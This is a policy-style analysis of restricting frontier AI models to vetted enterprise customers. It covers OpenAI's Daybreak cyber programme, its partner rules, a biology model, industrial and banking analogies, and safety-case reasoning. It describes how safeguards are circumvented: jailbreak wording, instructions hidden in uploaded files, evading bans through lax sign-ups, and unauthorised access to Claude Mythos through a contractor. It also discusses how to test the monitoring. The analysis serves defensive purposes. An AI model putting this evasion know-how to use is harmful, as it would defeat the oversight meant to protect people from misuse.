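The legal terms are in an addendum to the customer's contract. Under the version OpenAI used in August 2026, a customer could give access only to its own personnel with a valid need. It could not share credentials with outsiders, and it needed OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities. It also had to tell OpenAI about any material change to what it had written on the form, and failing to do so was a serious breach of contract. This duty would cover the chat assistant the bank added later,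 which would not appear on the ordinary sign-up forms.

The addendum also removed the usual cap on a customer's liability, which was a year's fees. The customer had to cover any third-party claim arising from a forbidden use of its credentials. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this were exempt. A large company could therefore lose far more than the price of its subscription.

The table combines the August addendum with OpenAI's guidance from November 2026 and separates what software enforces from what OpenAI must trust the customer to do.

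| Rule | What software enforces | What depends on the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved customers may use Daybreak | Nobody else can reach the cyber models or the reduced refusals | The customer must describe itself truthfully, though OpenAI verifies some of the answers |
| Only staff with a valid need may use it | Access stays off until an administrator turns it on for a role or a project | The customer decides who has a valid need |
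| No customer-facing products | On the API, Daybreak works only in projects where the customer has enabled it | The customer must not connect such a project to a public app |
| No resale or shared keys | For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests normally have to come from listed network addresses | The customer must not share keys or relay requests |
| Only systems the customer owns or has permission to test | The models may still refuse, and OpenAI monitors traffic for suspicious activity | The customer must really have permission |
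| Report changes to the application | Nothing | The whole duty |
| Cover claims from forbidden use | Nothing | The whole duty |

Software mostly controls which account and project a request comes from. Only the contract covers whom the customer is making the request for.

The IP allowlist is the strictest of these controls. The customer lists the network addresses its requests will come from. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, OpenAI then rejects requests from any other address, even those with a valid API key.

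Suppose the bank's security team gets GPT-6 Cyber and allows requests only from the bank's network address. If a thief copies the team's key and tries it at home, OpenAI returns an error. But if a programmer at the bank connects the chat assistant to the same project, questions from the app's 5 million users go through the bank's server. OpenAI accepts them because they come from an allowed address with a valid key.

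OpenAI checks only the last address before a request reaches it, so a relay inside the customer's network passes the check. The list of allowed addresses can have 50 entries, each of which may be a range, so 50 ranges of a common size, 256 addresses, would admit 12,800 addresses. The list also applies only to API requests, not to people who sign in to an OpenAI account. It protects well against stolen keys, but it can't stop a customer that chooses to redeploy the model.

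OpenAI has also changed how it separates Daybreak from a customer's other work. In June 2026, it told customers to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security. By November, a company could use an internal-only project inside an account that also served the public. This is more convenient, and it is still a technical barrier because each project has its own keys and Daybreak is off by default. But the bank's security team and its app programmers can now share an account, and somebody could connect the app to Daybreak by copying the wrong key.

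A ban makes violations easier to recognise. Under ordinary terms, a provider has to judge whether a shopper's question about a software flaw was harmful, whereas under Daybreak, OpenAI only has to learn that a shopper asked it. OpenAI might detect a public app from thousands of short requests on unrelated subjects at all hours. A customer that quietly shared its access with one other company would be much harder to notice, because the traffic could look like that of a slightly larger security team.

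The ban also depends on OpenAI approving the right people. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and asked their owners to apply again. The guide includes no number of accounts and no suggestion that anyone had misused them. The fault didn't involve Red, which has a separate approval process, but it shows that a list of verified users can contain people whose verification went wrong. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the programme's checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

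### The exception for security companies

Many organisations rely on outside suppliers for security work. They buy a product that monitors their computers, or hire a consultancy to test their security. A strict internal-use-only rule would prevent those suppliers from using Daybreak for their clients.

Internal use can be hard to define, because OpenAI lets Daybreak customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. The bank's security team could test a supplier's server with the supplier's permission. A consultancy doing the same work for a fee would not qualify, because OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. It directs companies that want to serve outsiders to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

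This programme began in June 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that the programme let participants use GPT-5.5, with fewer refusals, in the security products and services they provide. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reports that the cybersecurity companies Darktrace and Check Point were among those that joined to build OpenAI's models into what they sell. OpenAI expanded the programme in August. Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, a reprint of the announcement, names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. They can use Blue or Red, depending on the work.

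OpenAI offers partners two ways to serve their clients. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". In a managed service, the partner's trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the client receives the outcome.

Partners also build and validate their product or service with OpenAI's engineers before launch. OpenAI once required a similar review for every public application of GPT-3. This is feasible again because OpenAI has to review only a small group of security companies rather than everyone who wants to build a chatbot.

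The safeguards after launch are less definite. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, they "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. The safeguards might therefore differ between partners, and anyone relying on them would have to ask which ones each partner uses.

OpenAI has a separate exception for government work. Under the August addendum, contractors and security vendors could use the government version of the programme, but only to support the work OpenAI had approved.

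### Access, a function or an outcome

OpenAI says that access to the underlying models stays with the partner and "is not transferred directly to the customer". A partner's client can still receive a function built on the model, or the results of work the partner's staff did with it. How much protection this restriction gives depends on what a malicious client could do with each.

A hypothetical security firm has 200 testers and 4,000 client companies. One client is a front for a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers.

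If the firm passed on access, it would give each client a login and forward whatever the client typed. The criminal could describe the hospital's systems, ask for an exploit, try it, and send back the error message. Only OpenAI's monitoring and the model's refusals, which Daybreak would already have reduced, could stop him. If ten people at each client had a login, 40,000 outsiders could send open-ended requests, compared with 200 testers. The partner programme is meant to prevent this.

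If the firm gives clients only one function of the model, it might sell a scanner. A client uploads a program's code and gets back a list of flaws with a patch for each. The criminal can't ask the scanner for an exploit, but he can upload a copy of open-source software that the hospital runs and learn where it is weak. Showing only the patches only partly helps, because a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the patch.

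So the firm has to control what clients put into the scanner as well as what comes out. Before scanning a website, it could ask the client to prove they control the site by placing a code on one of its pages, which the criminal couldn't do on the hospital's site. This doesn't work for open-source code, since anyone may have a copy. The firm also has to test whether instructions hidden in an uploaded file can make the model do something other than scan. If they can, the scanner gives the criminal some of the access the firm meant to withhold.

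If the firm passes on only an outcome, one of its testers uses the model and the client receives a report. The criminal has to convince the tester that the hospital ordered the work, perhaps with a forged letter and an accomplice who answers the phone. If he succeeds, the report may give him what he needs. But it covers only one hospital, and to get it he has to pay the firm and deal with an expert who might become suspicious. With access to the model, he could try dozens of hospitals in a night.

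A model's output can be dangerous regardless of who requested it. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that, in testing, GPT-5.6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and that an attacker could have combined them. Google later fixed one of them. Until a fix exists, an attacker would value a report of such a flaw as much as a defender would.

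Some of this risk disappears if the report goes only to the people who maintain the software. They can already change the code, so they gain little they could misuse. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run an initiative of this kind, Patch the Planet, to help widely used open-source projects find and fix flaws. According to ITPro, more than 30 projects, including the programming language Python, had agreed to take part by June.

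A managed service can also give clients access to the model without anyone intending it. Suppose a client emails a question each morning, and a busy tester pastes it into the model and sends back the answer. The tester is operating the model, as OpenAI requires, but the client is choosing the requests and getting the model's replies a few hours late. For the service to limit clients' access, the tester has to decide what to ask the model and what to give the client. The firm could check this by comparing a sample of clients' emails with its logs.

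The outcome route still gives the clearer limit of the two routes OpenAI permits. Only the firm's 200 testers can write their own requests, however many clients the firm signs. With a function, the limit depends on how well the firm built the product, and OpenAI would have to test each partner's product separately to determine that limit.

### A biology model and Claude Mythos

OpenAI relies even more on limiting who can use GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology and drug discovery. It released the model in June 2026 to approved organisations only, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It also runs the model without the automated monitors that its more widely available flagship models have to block unsafe answers in real time.

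The model still has some protection. OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and uses classifiers to detect misuse. Specialists review some of what the classifiers flag. But without real-time blocking, a dangerous answer may reach the user before anyone looks at it. If an approved laboratory put the model in a public app, OpenAI would therefore lose more of its protection than it would with an ordinary model.

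OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate scientific mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control access. Approved customers must limit the model to authorised users with a legitimate need, and remove access for anyone who no longer needs it. They must also have controls against misuse by insiders.

OpenAI also "seeks to monitor" for material changes in a customer's approved use, "deployment pathway, or user population". Changes like these turned the bank's 500 users into 5 million. OpenAI looks for them using several signals, including information from the customer and signs of unusual activity on the customer's account. If it finds a problem, it can ask questions, narrow the customer's access or revoke it. This is a better commitment than a sign-up form that nobody renews, but a customer can delay discovery by hiding the change.

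These conditions seem to allow a laboratory to use the model in research for other companies, if OpenAI approves. The laboratory's own scientists would be the authorised users, and clients would receive results. A malicious client would have to get a harmful request past those scientists, who should be better than a general software company at recognising one.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. According to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026), Anthropic limited it to a "handpicked group of tech and security firms" so that bad actors couldn't use it as a weapon. OpenAI planned in April to verify a larger group of thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

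A handpicked group of customers is easier to know well, but a security firm in that group may protect thousands of other companies. The reach of a restricted Mythos model therefore depends on whether each firm's agreement with Anthropic lets it put the model in a product for those companies.

### What small organisations lose

A provider that bans redeployment can state a limit on users that doesn't grow whenever a customer launches an app. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations. If each organisation gave 20 people access, that would be 40,000 end users. One ordinary customer with an app like Lovable's could serve 200 times as many.

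Forbidding redeployment hurts organisations that would have bought the model's help from someone other than the provider. The garden centre may have 30 employees and nobody who understands computer security. It could apply to Daybreak itself, but OpenAI may ask about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities, and the garden centre has none. Even if OpenAI approved it, nobody there would know what to ask the model or whether a patch was safe to install.

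OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the case for wider access. It argues that attackers will increasingly use AI to work at unprecedented speed and scale, and that defenders have limited time to prepare. When OpenAI expanded the partner programme, it said that too many defenders still lacked access to its most capable models. OpenAI sells that access, so it has a commercial reason to take this view, but the refusal rates Axios reported suggest the problem is real.

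Price is part of the problem. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, giving priority to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

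Free access doesn't help an organisation much if it lacks the staff to use it. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance as well as up to $1 million in credits. The garden centre probably doesn't qualify for the subsidy, and a security product or a consultancy would suit it better.

A small organisation may not lose much without Daybreak, though. OpenAI considers its general models, with their standard safeguards, suitable for reviewing code and writing patches. In June, it said that GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, the predecessor of Blue, could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. Most defenders therefore don't need the models that can write exploits, and a ban on redeploying only those models would have little effect on the rest of the market.

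Fulgence Amegble, a network specialist at BestSelf Behavioral, told UC Today (*OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*) that OpenAI is trying to equip defenders "without creating a new distribution path for offensive misuse". But the partner programme is itself a distribution path, so its safety depends on limiting clients to functions and outcomes.

The programme helps small buyers more than small sellers. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to use clear, objective criteria to decide who gets access, and to make advanced defensive tools available to legitimate users "large and small". Identity checks can meet both aims, but OpenAI accepts partners only if it considers their plans a good fit, and most of those it has named are large companies. A two-person consultancy that tests websites for local shops could join Daybreak to protect its own computers, but it couldn't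 use Daybreak for the shops unless OpenAI accepted it as a partner. The shops may not be able to afford a large partner such as Accenture.

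## How do other industries rely on conditions handed to a downstream company?

Suppliers of car parts and railway equipment rely on the companies that buy from them to meet safety conditions, and the industries' safety standards require those companies to show that they have met them. Banks that move money for other banks' customers have a looser arrangement, closer to the one AI providers use. An ordinary OpenAI API customer only promises to follow the rules, although a security company that joins OpenAI's Daybreak partner programme has to validate its product with OpenAI's engineers before launch.

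### Car parts made for no particular car

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, a supplier may develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the car will require of the part and how the rest of the car will behave. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes the standard as allowing the part to be used in several vehicles on the condition that the "validity of its assumptions" can be established during integration, when the carmaker builds the part into the vehicle.

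Suppose a supplier makes a sensor that detects a hand trapped in an electric window. In its safety argument, the supplier assumes that the car will stop the window's motor within 20 milliseconds of the signal. A carmaker measures 35 milliseconds in its own design, so it can't rely on that argument as it stands. *Certify the Uncertified* says that someone has to analyse the impact of such a mismatch. If the window moves at 10 centimetres a second, it travels another 1.5 millimetres in the extra 15 milliseconds, which may be harmless. If it isn't, the carmaker has to make the motor stop sooner or choose a different sensor.

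The supplier can't leave all the testing to the carmaker. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a paper on chip designs with many optional settings, explains that the supplier should verify every configuration or give reasons for leaving some out.

A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. This is closer to the problem with a language model, which can give a dangerous answer while working as built. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses an automated car's path. The supplier documents its assumptions about the car, the conditions it knows can make the planner perform badly, and what goes wrong in each. It can also set a target for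 how often these failures may occur. The carmaker must then confirm that the assumptions hold in the whole vehicle.

The carmaker makes the final safety argument for the car, so the supplier may never need to see the carmaker's test results unless an assumption turns out to be false. An AI provider that counts its customers' safeguards in its own safety case makes the argument itself, so it needs those customers to send back their evidence about the safeguards.

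### Open conditions on the railway

The European standard for electronic railway signalling, EN 50129, is more explicit. A supplier's safety case must list its safety-related application conditions, which are what others must do to keep the equipment safe. The next company must then show in its own safety case that it has met each condition or passed it on as one of its own.

An axle counter counts the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track to determine whether a train is still there. Its maker might, for example, require installers to keep it a certain distance from power cables, and require staff to confirm that the track is empty before they reset the counter to zero after a fault. The company that builds the signalling system can meet the cable condition and prove it with drawings and measurements. But it doesn't employ the signallers, so it passes the reset condition to the railway,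 which has to add it to its operating rules and train people to follow it.

If the axle counter's maker lists 40 conditions, and the signalling company meets 31 and adds 6 of its own, the railway receives 15. Anyone who reads the two safety cases can check that each of the original 40 was either met or passed on.

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), an independent assessor must examine a railway system and its safety case before anyone can consider an application for safety approval. The assessor can therefore see if a condition in the safety case has neither evidence that it was met nor a new party responsible for it. Flow-down clauses in AI contracts don't provide this check, so a company can fail to pass on a rule without anyone noticing.

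The white paper reports that a European regulation requires railway operators to apply a common risk assessment method to every technical, organisational or operational change. Under a rule like this, the bank from the earlier example would have to reassess the risks before opening its internal model to app users.

Some railway conditions still depend on people behaving properly. A tired signaller may reset the counter without checking the track. But the railway knows who its signallers are, trains them and can remove them from duty, so it is more credible to assume that they will follow the procedure than that the public won't misuse an app.

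### Another bank's customers

A Ghanaian bank may open an account at a bank in New York so that it can make payments in dollars. When one of its customers pays an American supplier, the New York bank moves the money. The New York bank is called the correspondent, and the Ghanaian bank is called the respondent. If a small rural bank makes dollar payments through the Ghanaian bank's account, it has a nested relationship with the correspondent, much like a shop that reaches a model through a software firm and a router.

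The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. FATF's non-binding *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) explains that a correspondent bank has to check the respondent bank itself, including its owners, reputation and controls against money laundering, but does not have to carry out due diligence on each of the respondent's customers.

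FATF wrote the guidance partly because banks were cutting off whole countries and classes of customer to avoid risk, which it calls de-risking. One cause was confusion over the phrase "know your customer's customer", which some banks had taken as a duty. FATF also described respondent banks closing their riskiest clients' accounts to keep their own correspondent bank. It worried that de-risking would push payments into less regulated channels. An AI provider that demanded the identity of every end user might similarly push some small app makers to models with fewer controls.

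The correspondent still has to learn a lot about the people it serves indirectly. The table compares some of FATF's measures with the closest arrangements among the AI providers discussed so far.

| Measure in FATF's guidance | Closest arrangement for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Find out what types of customers the respondent will serve, and how | Anthropic's form on Bedrock, with internal users, external users or both |
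| Know about any nested banks and where they operate | xAI's order form, which can allow a customer's end users to build their own products |
| Look for nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed | OpenAI's monitoring for changes in who uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| Ask the respondent about a suspicious payment | Anthropic's right to make reasonable requests for information |
| Consider separate accounts for a client's own business and its customers' business | OpenAI's internal-only projects for Daybreak |
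| Review the relationship periodically | None mentioned on the ordinary sign-up routes |

Most of these measures exist somewhere in the AI industry, but several apply only to specialised models with few customers.

FATF is stricter about payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers use directly, for instance by writing cheques on them. *FATF Recommendation 13 Correspondent Banking*, from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, reproduces the rule that the correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has carried out due diligence on these customers and can provide the information on request. The 2016 guidance adds that the correspondent should be able to identify the account's ultimate user. The AI equivalent would be a stricter rule for pass-through access than for bounded products, so an app with an open chat box would have to identify its users but one that only labels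 payments would not.

When a payment looks suspicious, the correspondent can ask how long the respondent has known the customer, where the money came from and what the payment was for. If the respondent doesn't answer in time, the correspondent may file a report with the authorities and reassess the relationship. The respondent can usually answer, because it is a regulated institution with its own legal duty to identify its customers. The garden centre has no duty to identify its shoppers. FATF's rules also require international transfers to carry information about the payer and the recipient, while a request to a model need not identify its sender.

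FATF adopted its current Recommendations in 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Its published log of changes, which stops at February 2025, lists no change to the rule on correspondent banking. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, still cited the 2016 guidance in the copy of its guidelines on the Bank for International Settlements website in August 2026.

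The rule on payment information changed in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the recipient's bank should now guard against payments to the wrong person, for example by matching the name to the account number. In 2026, FATF consulted on draft guidance to help banks apply the revised rule. The draft does not change the obligations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

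### Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies supplied software that connected banks to finance apps, whose makers offered banking services to the public but were not banks. It held roughly the position that routers and app builders hold for AI models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) calls this technology a "bridge". Synapse began opening bank accounts for about 100 such companies and their users in 2014, according to McWilliams (2024). It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and Jelena McWilliams became the trustee in charge of it the next month.

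Much of the money was in pooled accounts, where a bank held one large balance for many people and Synapse kept the list of who owned what. McWilliams compared the list with the balances, and Banking Dive reports that in June 2024 she found that the banks held about $180 million for end users who should have had $265 million.

The banks later reported that they had held $219 million in May 2024, and by January 2025 they had returned more than $192 million of it. In *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fourteenth Status Report*, McWilliams (2025) still estimated a shortfall of $65 million to $95 million. The shortfall apparently existed before the bankruptcy, but she hadn't established its exact size or cause. She also lacked the resources to investigate further, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

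National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026) blames a breakdown in record-keeping, because Synapse could not reliably match customers to their shares of the pooled accounts. This explains why they couldn't get their money promptly, but not where the missing money went.

AMG National Trust, one of the four banks involved, described its position in a statement attached to McWilliams's report. It held the money in an account for Synapse's brokerage subsidiary and didn't track individual end users' balances because those users were not its clients. When Synapse moved money between banks in bulk, it didn't tell AMG whose money it was. AMG paid out 99.7% of what it held, following Synapse's final list. But when unpaid customers of two apps, Juno and Yotta, asked AMG for help, it couldn't trace their money. AMG believed the main problem was a shortfall at another bank, Evolve, although McWilliams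 did not endorse the banks' statements.

A provider that receives a router's requests without user identifiers is in much the same position as AMG. If the router goes bankrupt or loses its records, the provider has no copy of the list.

The end users bore the cost. Many could not pay for food and basic living expenses, according to trustee McWilliams's letter to regulators, quoted in PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. In November 2025, the CFPB allocated about $46.2 million to Synapse's victims, according to its *Civil Penalty Fund*. That is between 49% and 71% of the estimated shortfall.

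US regulators have also acted against banks that serve apps in this way. The National Law Review counts seven that received consent orders, which are formal agreements to correct problems, between 2022 and 2025. PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reports that Lineage, another of Synapse's four banks, agreed to one in July 2026. Supervisors can therefore intervene when a bank loses track of the people behind an intermediary. The EU's rules for AI models impose no general duty to identify end users, so a regulator there would have less to enforce.

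People noticed when Synapse's records failed, because customers knew their balances and complained when they couldn't withdraw their money. An AI provider could have the wrong number of end users for years without anybody losing money or complaining. It could look for mismatches by comparing the number of users a business customer reports with the number of different safety identifiers that customer sends. If an app advertises 8 million active users but sends only 3,000 different identifiers in a month, the provider could ask whether most people never use the AI feature or many of them share an identifier.

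### A part with a known function

The car and railway schemes work partly because the supplier knows what its product is for. A window sensor detects hands and an axle counter counts wheels, so engineers can make a reasonable list of what might go wrong. They can't make such a list for a general-purpose model, for the reasons Khlaaf gave.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests using an assurance case, a structured argument like a safety case, to check manufacturers' and suppliers' assumptions about products that contain AI. The check would cover whether the manufacturer has considered the whole context of use and whether the supplier has considered how its component will fit into the product. Safety standards may prescribe techniques for finding these assumptions, but they leave implicit the claim that the resulting list is complete,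 while an assurance case has to justify that claim explicitly. The paper's example is an autonomous system built by one manufacturer, which is much easier to check than a model inside thousands of unrelated apps.

The car scheme would work fairly well for a product with narrow limits, such as the earlier bank app that uses a model to label payments. The provider could require that the bank's software write every request and that the app accept only one of 20 fixed labels as an answer. The bank could prove before launch that it meets both conditions. Even if someone hid an instruction in the description of a payment, they could get back only a wrong label, such as "groceries" for their rent. A general chat assistant has no comparable limit that the bank could test.

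Car engineers can also estimate how often fog will occur, and it won't become more common because a camera handles it badly. But people who want a dangerous answer will keep looking for wording that gets past a customer's filter. If one ordinary request in a million gets past the filter by chance, a customer with 10 million such requests a week would expect about ten failures. An attacker who finds wording that works, though, can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate measured before launch may no longer apply even if the customer hasn't changed its product.

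## How much weight can the restriction bear in a safety case?

Finding wording that gets past a filter takes an attacker time, and a developer can try to measure how much. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a safety case on that measurement. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer argues that its safeguards make dangerous help too slow to get, because it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

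The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one class of risks above a set threshold, such as a number of deaths a year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

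A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means more than two weeks of work.

### From hours to risk

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on both requests and answers. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to stop the ones it finds. If someone keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then bans it, and may report the person to the authorities. Because of a KYC check, a banned novice will struggle to open another account.

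To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to try to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice on this pathway would need. Each member tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each period of effort.

During this test, the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. It doesn't ban them, because a team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A separate red team estimates the penalty by trying to evade the KYC check, and experts adjust the estimate for methods the team can't legally use.

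A formula then turns time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant available. The difference, called the uplift, is the risk the assistant adds.

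The safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing novices down. Suppose a novice needs 100 useful answers and could get 10 a day from an unprotected assistant, which would take 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 40 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will give up before then.

### When a redeployer runs the sign-up page

Suppose 20 of those 30 extra days come from bans. The novice loses five accounts, and each takes four days to replace because of the KYC check.

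If the novice instead uses a redeployer's app that asks only for an email address, the provider's classifiers may catch the same requests and the app may close the same five accounts. But each new account takes ten minutes to open, so the bans delay the novice by less than an hour in total, and the attempt takes about 20 days instead of 40. If 10% of novices would persist for 40 days and 30% for 20 days, three times as many would reach the end of the attempt. The figures are invented, but the two cases differ only in who runs the sign-up page.

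The example also assumes that somebody can ban the individual, and without safety identifiers only the redeployer can.

A redeployer can also make a ban harder to get around, as the bank's identity checks would. But novices can choose where to sign up, so if 99 apps require identity documents and one accepts any email address, a banned novice will go to that one. The safety case should therefore use the time penalty for the redeployer that is easiest to rejoin. An average over all 100 would make bans look far more effective than they are.

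Clymer and colleagues write that the developer needs to test the KYC check only once for a given set of measures. That is manageable for a developer with one sign-up page, but a provider with 1,000 redeployers could have 1,000 sets of measures to test, and each redeployer could change its measures at any time.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place also becomes harder to defend. One piece of evidence in the example is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But a redeployer can remove its own login, and has a reason to, because every extra sign-up step loses it some customers.

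The paper doesn't discuss this problem. It covers safeguards that developers apply to AI assistant APIs, which businesses build products on, but it doesn't mention third-party products, resellers or the people behind a customer. A worked example has to leave things out, and this one acknowledges that some of its parameters are uncertain. But a provider that copied its structure would also fail to account for these products, resellers and people.

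AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a similar limit. It defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by frontier AI developers, which doesn't obviously include a retailer's login page. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) had raised the wider problem earlier, in comments on draft US guidance. It warned that developers' risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to downstream applications, and wanted developers to disclose their uncertainty to the companies building those applications.

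A provider could repair the argument by counting only the safeguards it runs itself and setting the ban penalty to zero for all redeployed traffic. In the example, it would then have to show that the risk stays below the threshold even when an attempt takes only 20 days. If it can, the safety case holds without the restriction; otherwise, the provider needs evidence about the redeployers.

### What Google DeepMind adds

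*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published a month before the example safety case, treats access restrictions as one of several layers. Besides the checks on users and uses described earlier, it includes some warning signs borrowed from banking. A provider could watch for more usage than it expected from a customer, abrupt changes in activity, and a change of account owner.

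The bank's new chat assistant would probably set off the first of these, since 500 analysts wouldn't send 10 million requests a week. But the provider needs to know how much traffic to expect from the analysts. A software company whose coding agents run all day could add a small public product without a noticeable rise in traffic.

The paper also describes a way to restrict only a dangerous capability. Everyone gets the general model, and a permission check runs only when someone tries to use that capability. In principle, this would suit redeployment well. The garden centre could offer its assistant to every shopper, and only a shopper who asked for help with an attack would have to pass the check.

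But the check has to identify the shopper, and the API key identifies only an approved customer. So the provider would have to either refuse the capability to all redeployed traffic or find a way to recognise approved individuals inside other companies' apps.

The DeepMind paper calls access control for AI "still an emerging area". It also says that red teams can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The formula from Clymer and colleagues is one attempt to relate the two.

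### Splitting the claim into four

The DeepMind paper suggests testing a safety case by picking an assumption it depends on and looking for cases where the assumption fails. A provider that relies on an enterprise-only restriction might assume that "only vetted people can reach this capability". This is too broad to test directly, but it can be split into four claims:

1. The provider has vetted every customer.
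2. Each customer keeps access to its own staff, or gives outsiders only a bounded product.
3. The provider notices breaches in time.
4. The provider can then cut off access.

In a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until there are convincing arguments that it is safe, as Buhl and colleagues explain. A provider therefore can't assume that any of the four claims is true without evidence for it.

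*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, describes how a developer might vet customers thoroughly. An organisation applies for access, and for higher levels it may have to describe its intended use and name the staff who would use the model. The developer or a third party carries out know-your-customer checks. Approved users then log in with hardware security keys, and for riskier models they might have to use secured terminals in controlled facilities.

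The provider's evidence would be its records of these steps, including how many applicants it turned away, and the results of test applications from invented companies. Accepting even one obviously unsuitable applicant would cast doubt on the claim, as PIRG's toy company did for self-service accounts. A customer can also change owners later, as Cursor did.

Providers don't always explain why they consider their measures sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 10% for proof that its containment measures would meet its own threshold. The reviewers want the company to set out that proof in advance.

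*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists evidence that a developer could give about access by its employees and contractors. This includes the rules for who gets access, roughly how many people have each level of access, how many can use versions with reduced safety filters, and how the developer deals with insiders whose behaviour causes concern. A provider could require the same information from each customer.

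For a bounded product, the provider would need test results showing what happens when outsiders try to make the product do something else. If customers had to prove they met the provider's conditions, as companies do in the railway scheme, the provider wouldn't have to run every test itself.

One person with legitimate access can defeat this claim by letting others in. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, the group said it had no malicious purpose, and Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment.

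This was a single incident, and it involved a contractor rather than a customer that launched an app. But it happened with one of the most tightly restricted models on the market. A provider with thousands of customers would find it hard to argue that none of them has a similar contractor.

**Noticing breaches.** The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so Anthropic either hadn't noticed the breach or hadn't yet cut off the group's access. A safety case can't show that a provider notices breaches "in time" without setting a deadline.

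Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to respond to rising risk. In their simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after a jailbreak defeats every safeguard, because novices need time to finish their attempts. The three months depend on example settings, and a one-month response would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days. But a provider could estimate how quickly it has to find an unauthorised public app by rerunning the simulation with a sudden rise in users instead of a jailbreak.

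The developer could then test its monitoring with planted breaches. For example, it might ask a trusted customer to give 50 outsiders access without telling the monitoring team, then count the days until somebody notices. If that took six months and the deadline was three, the claim would fail.

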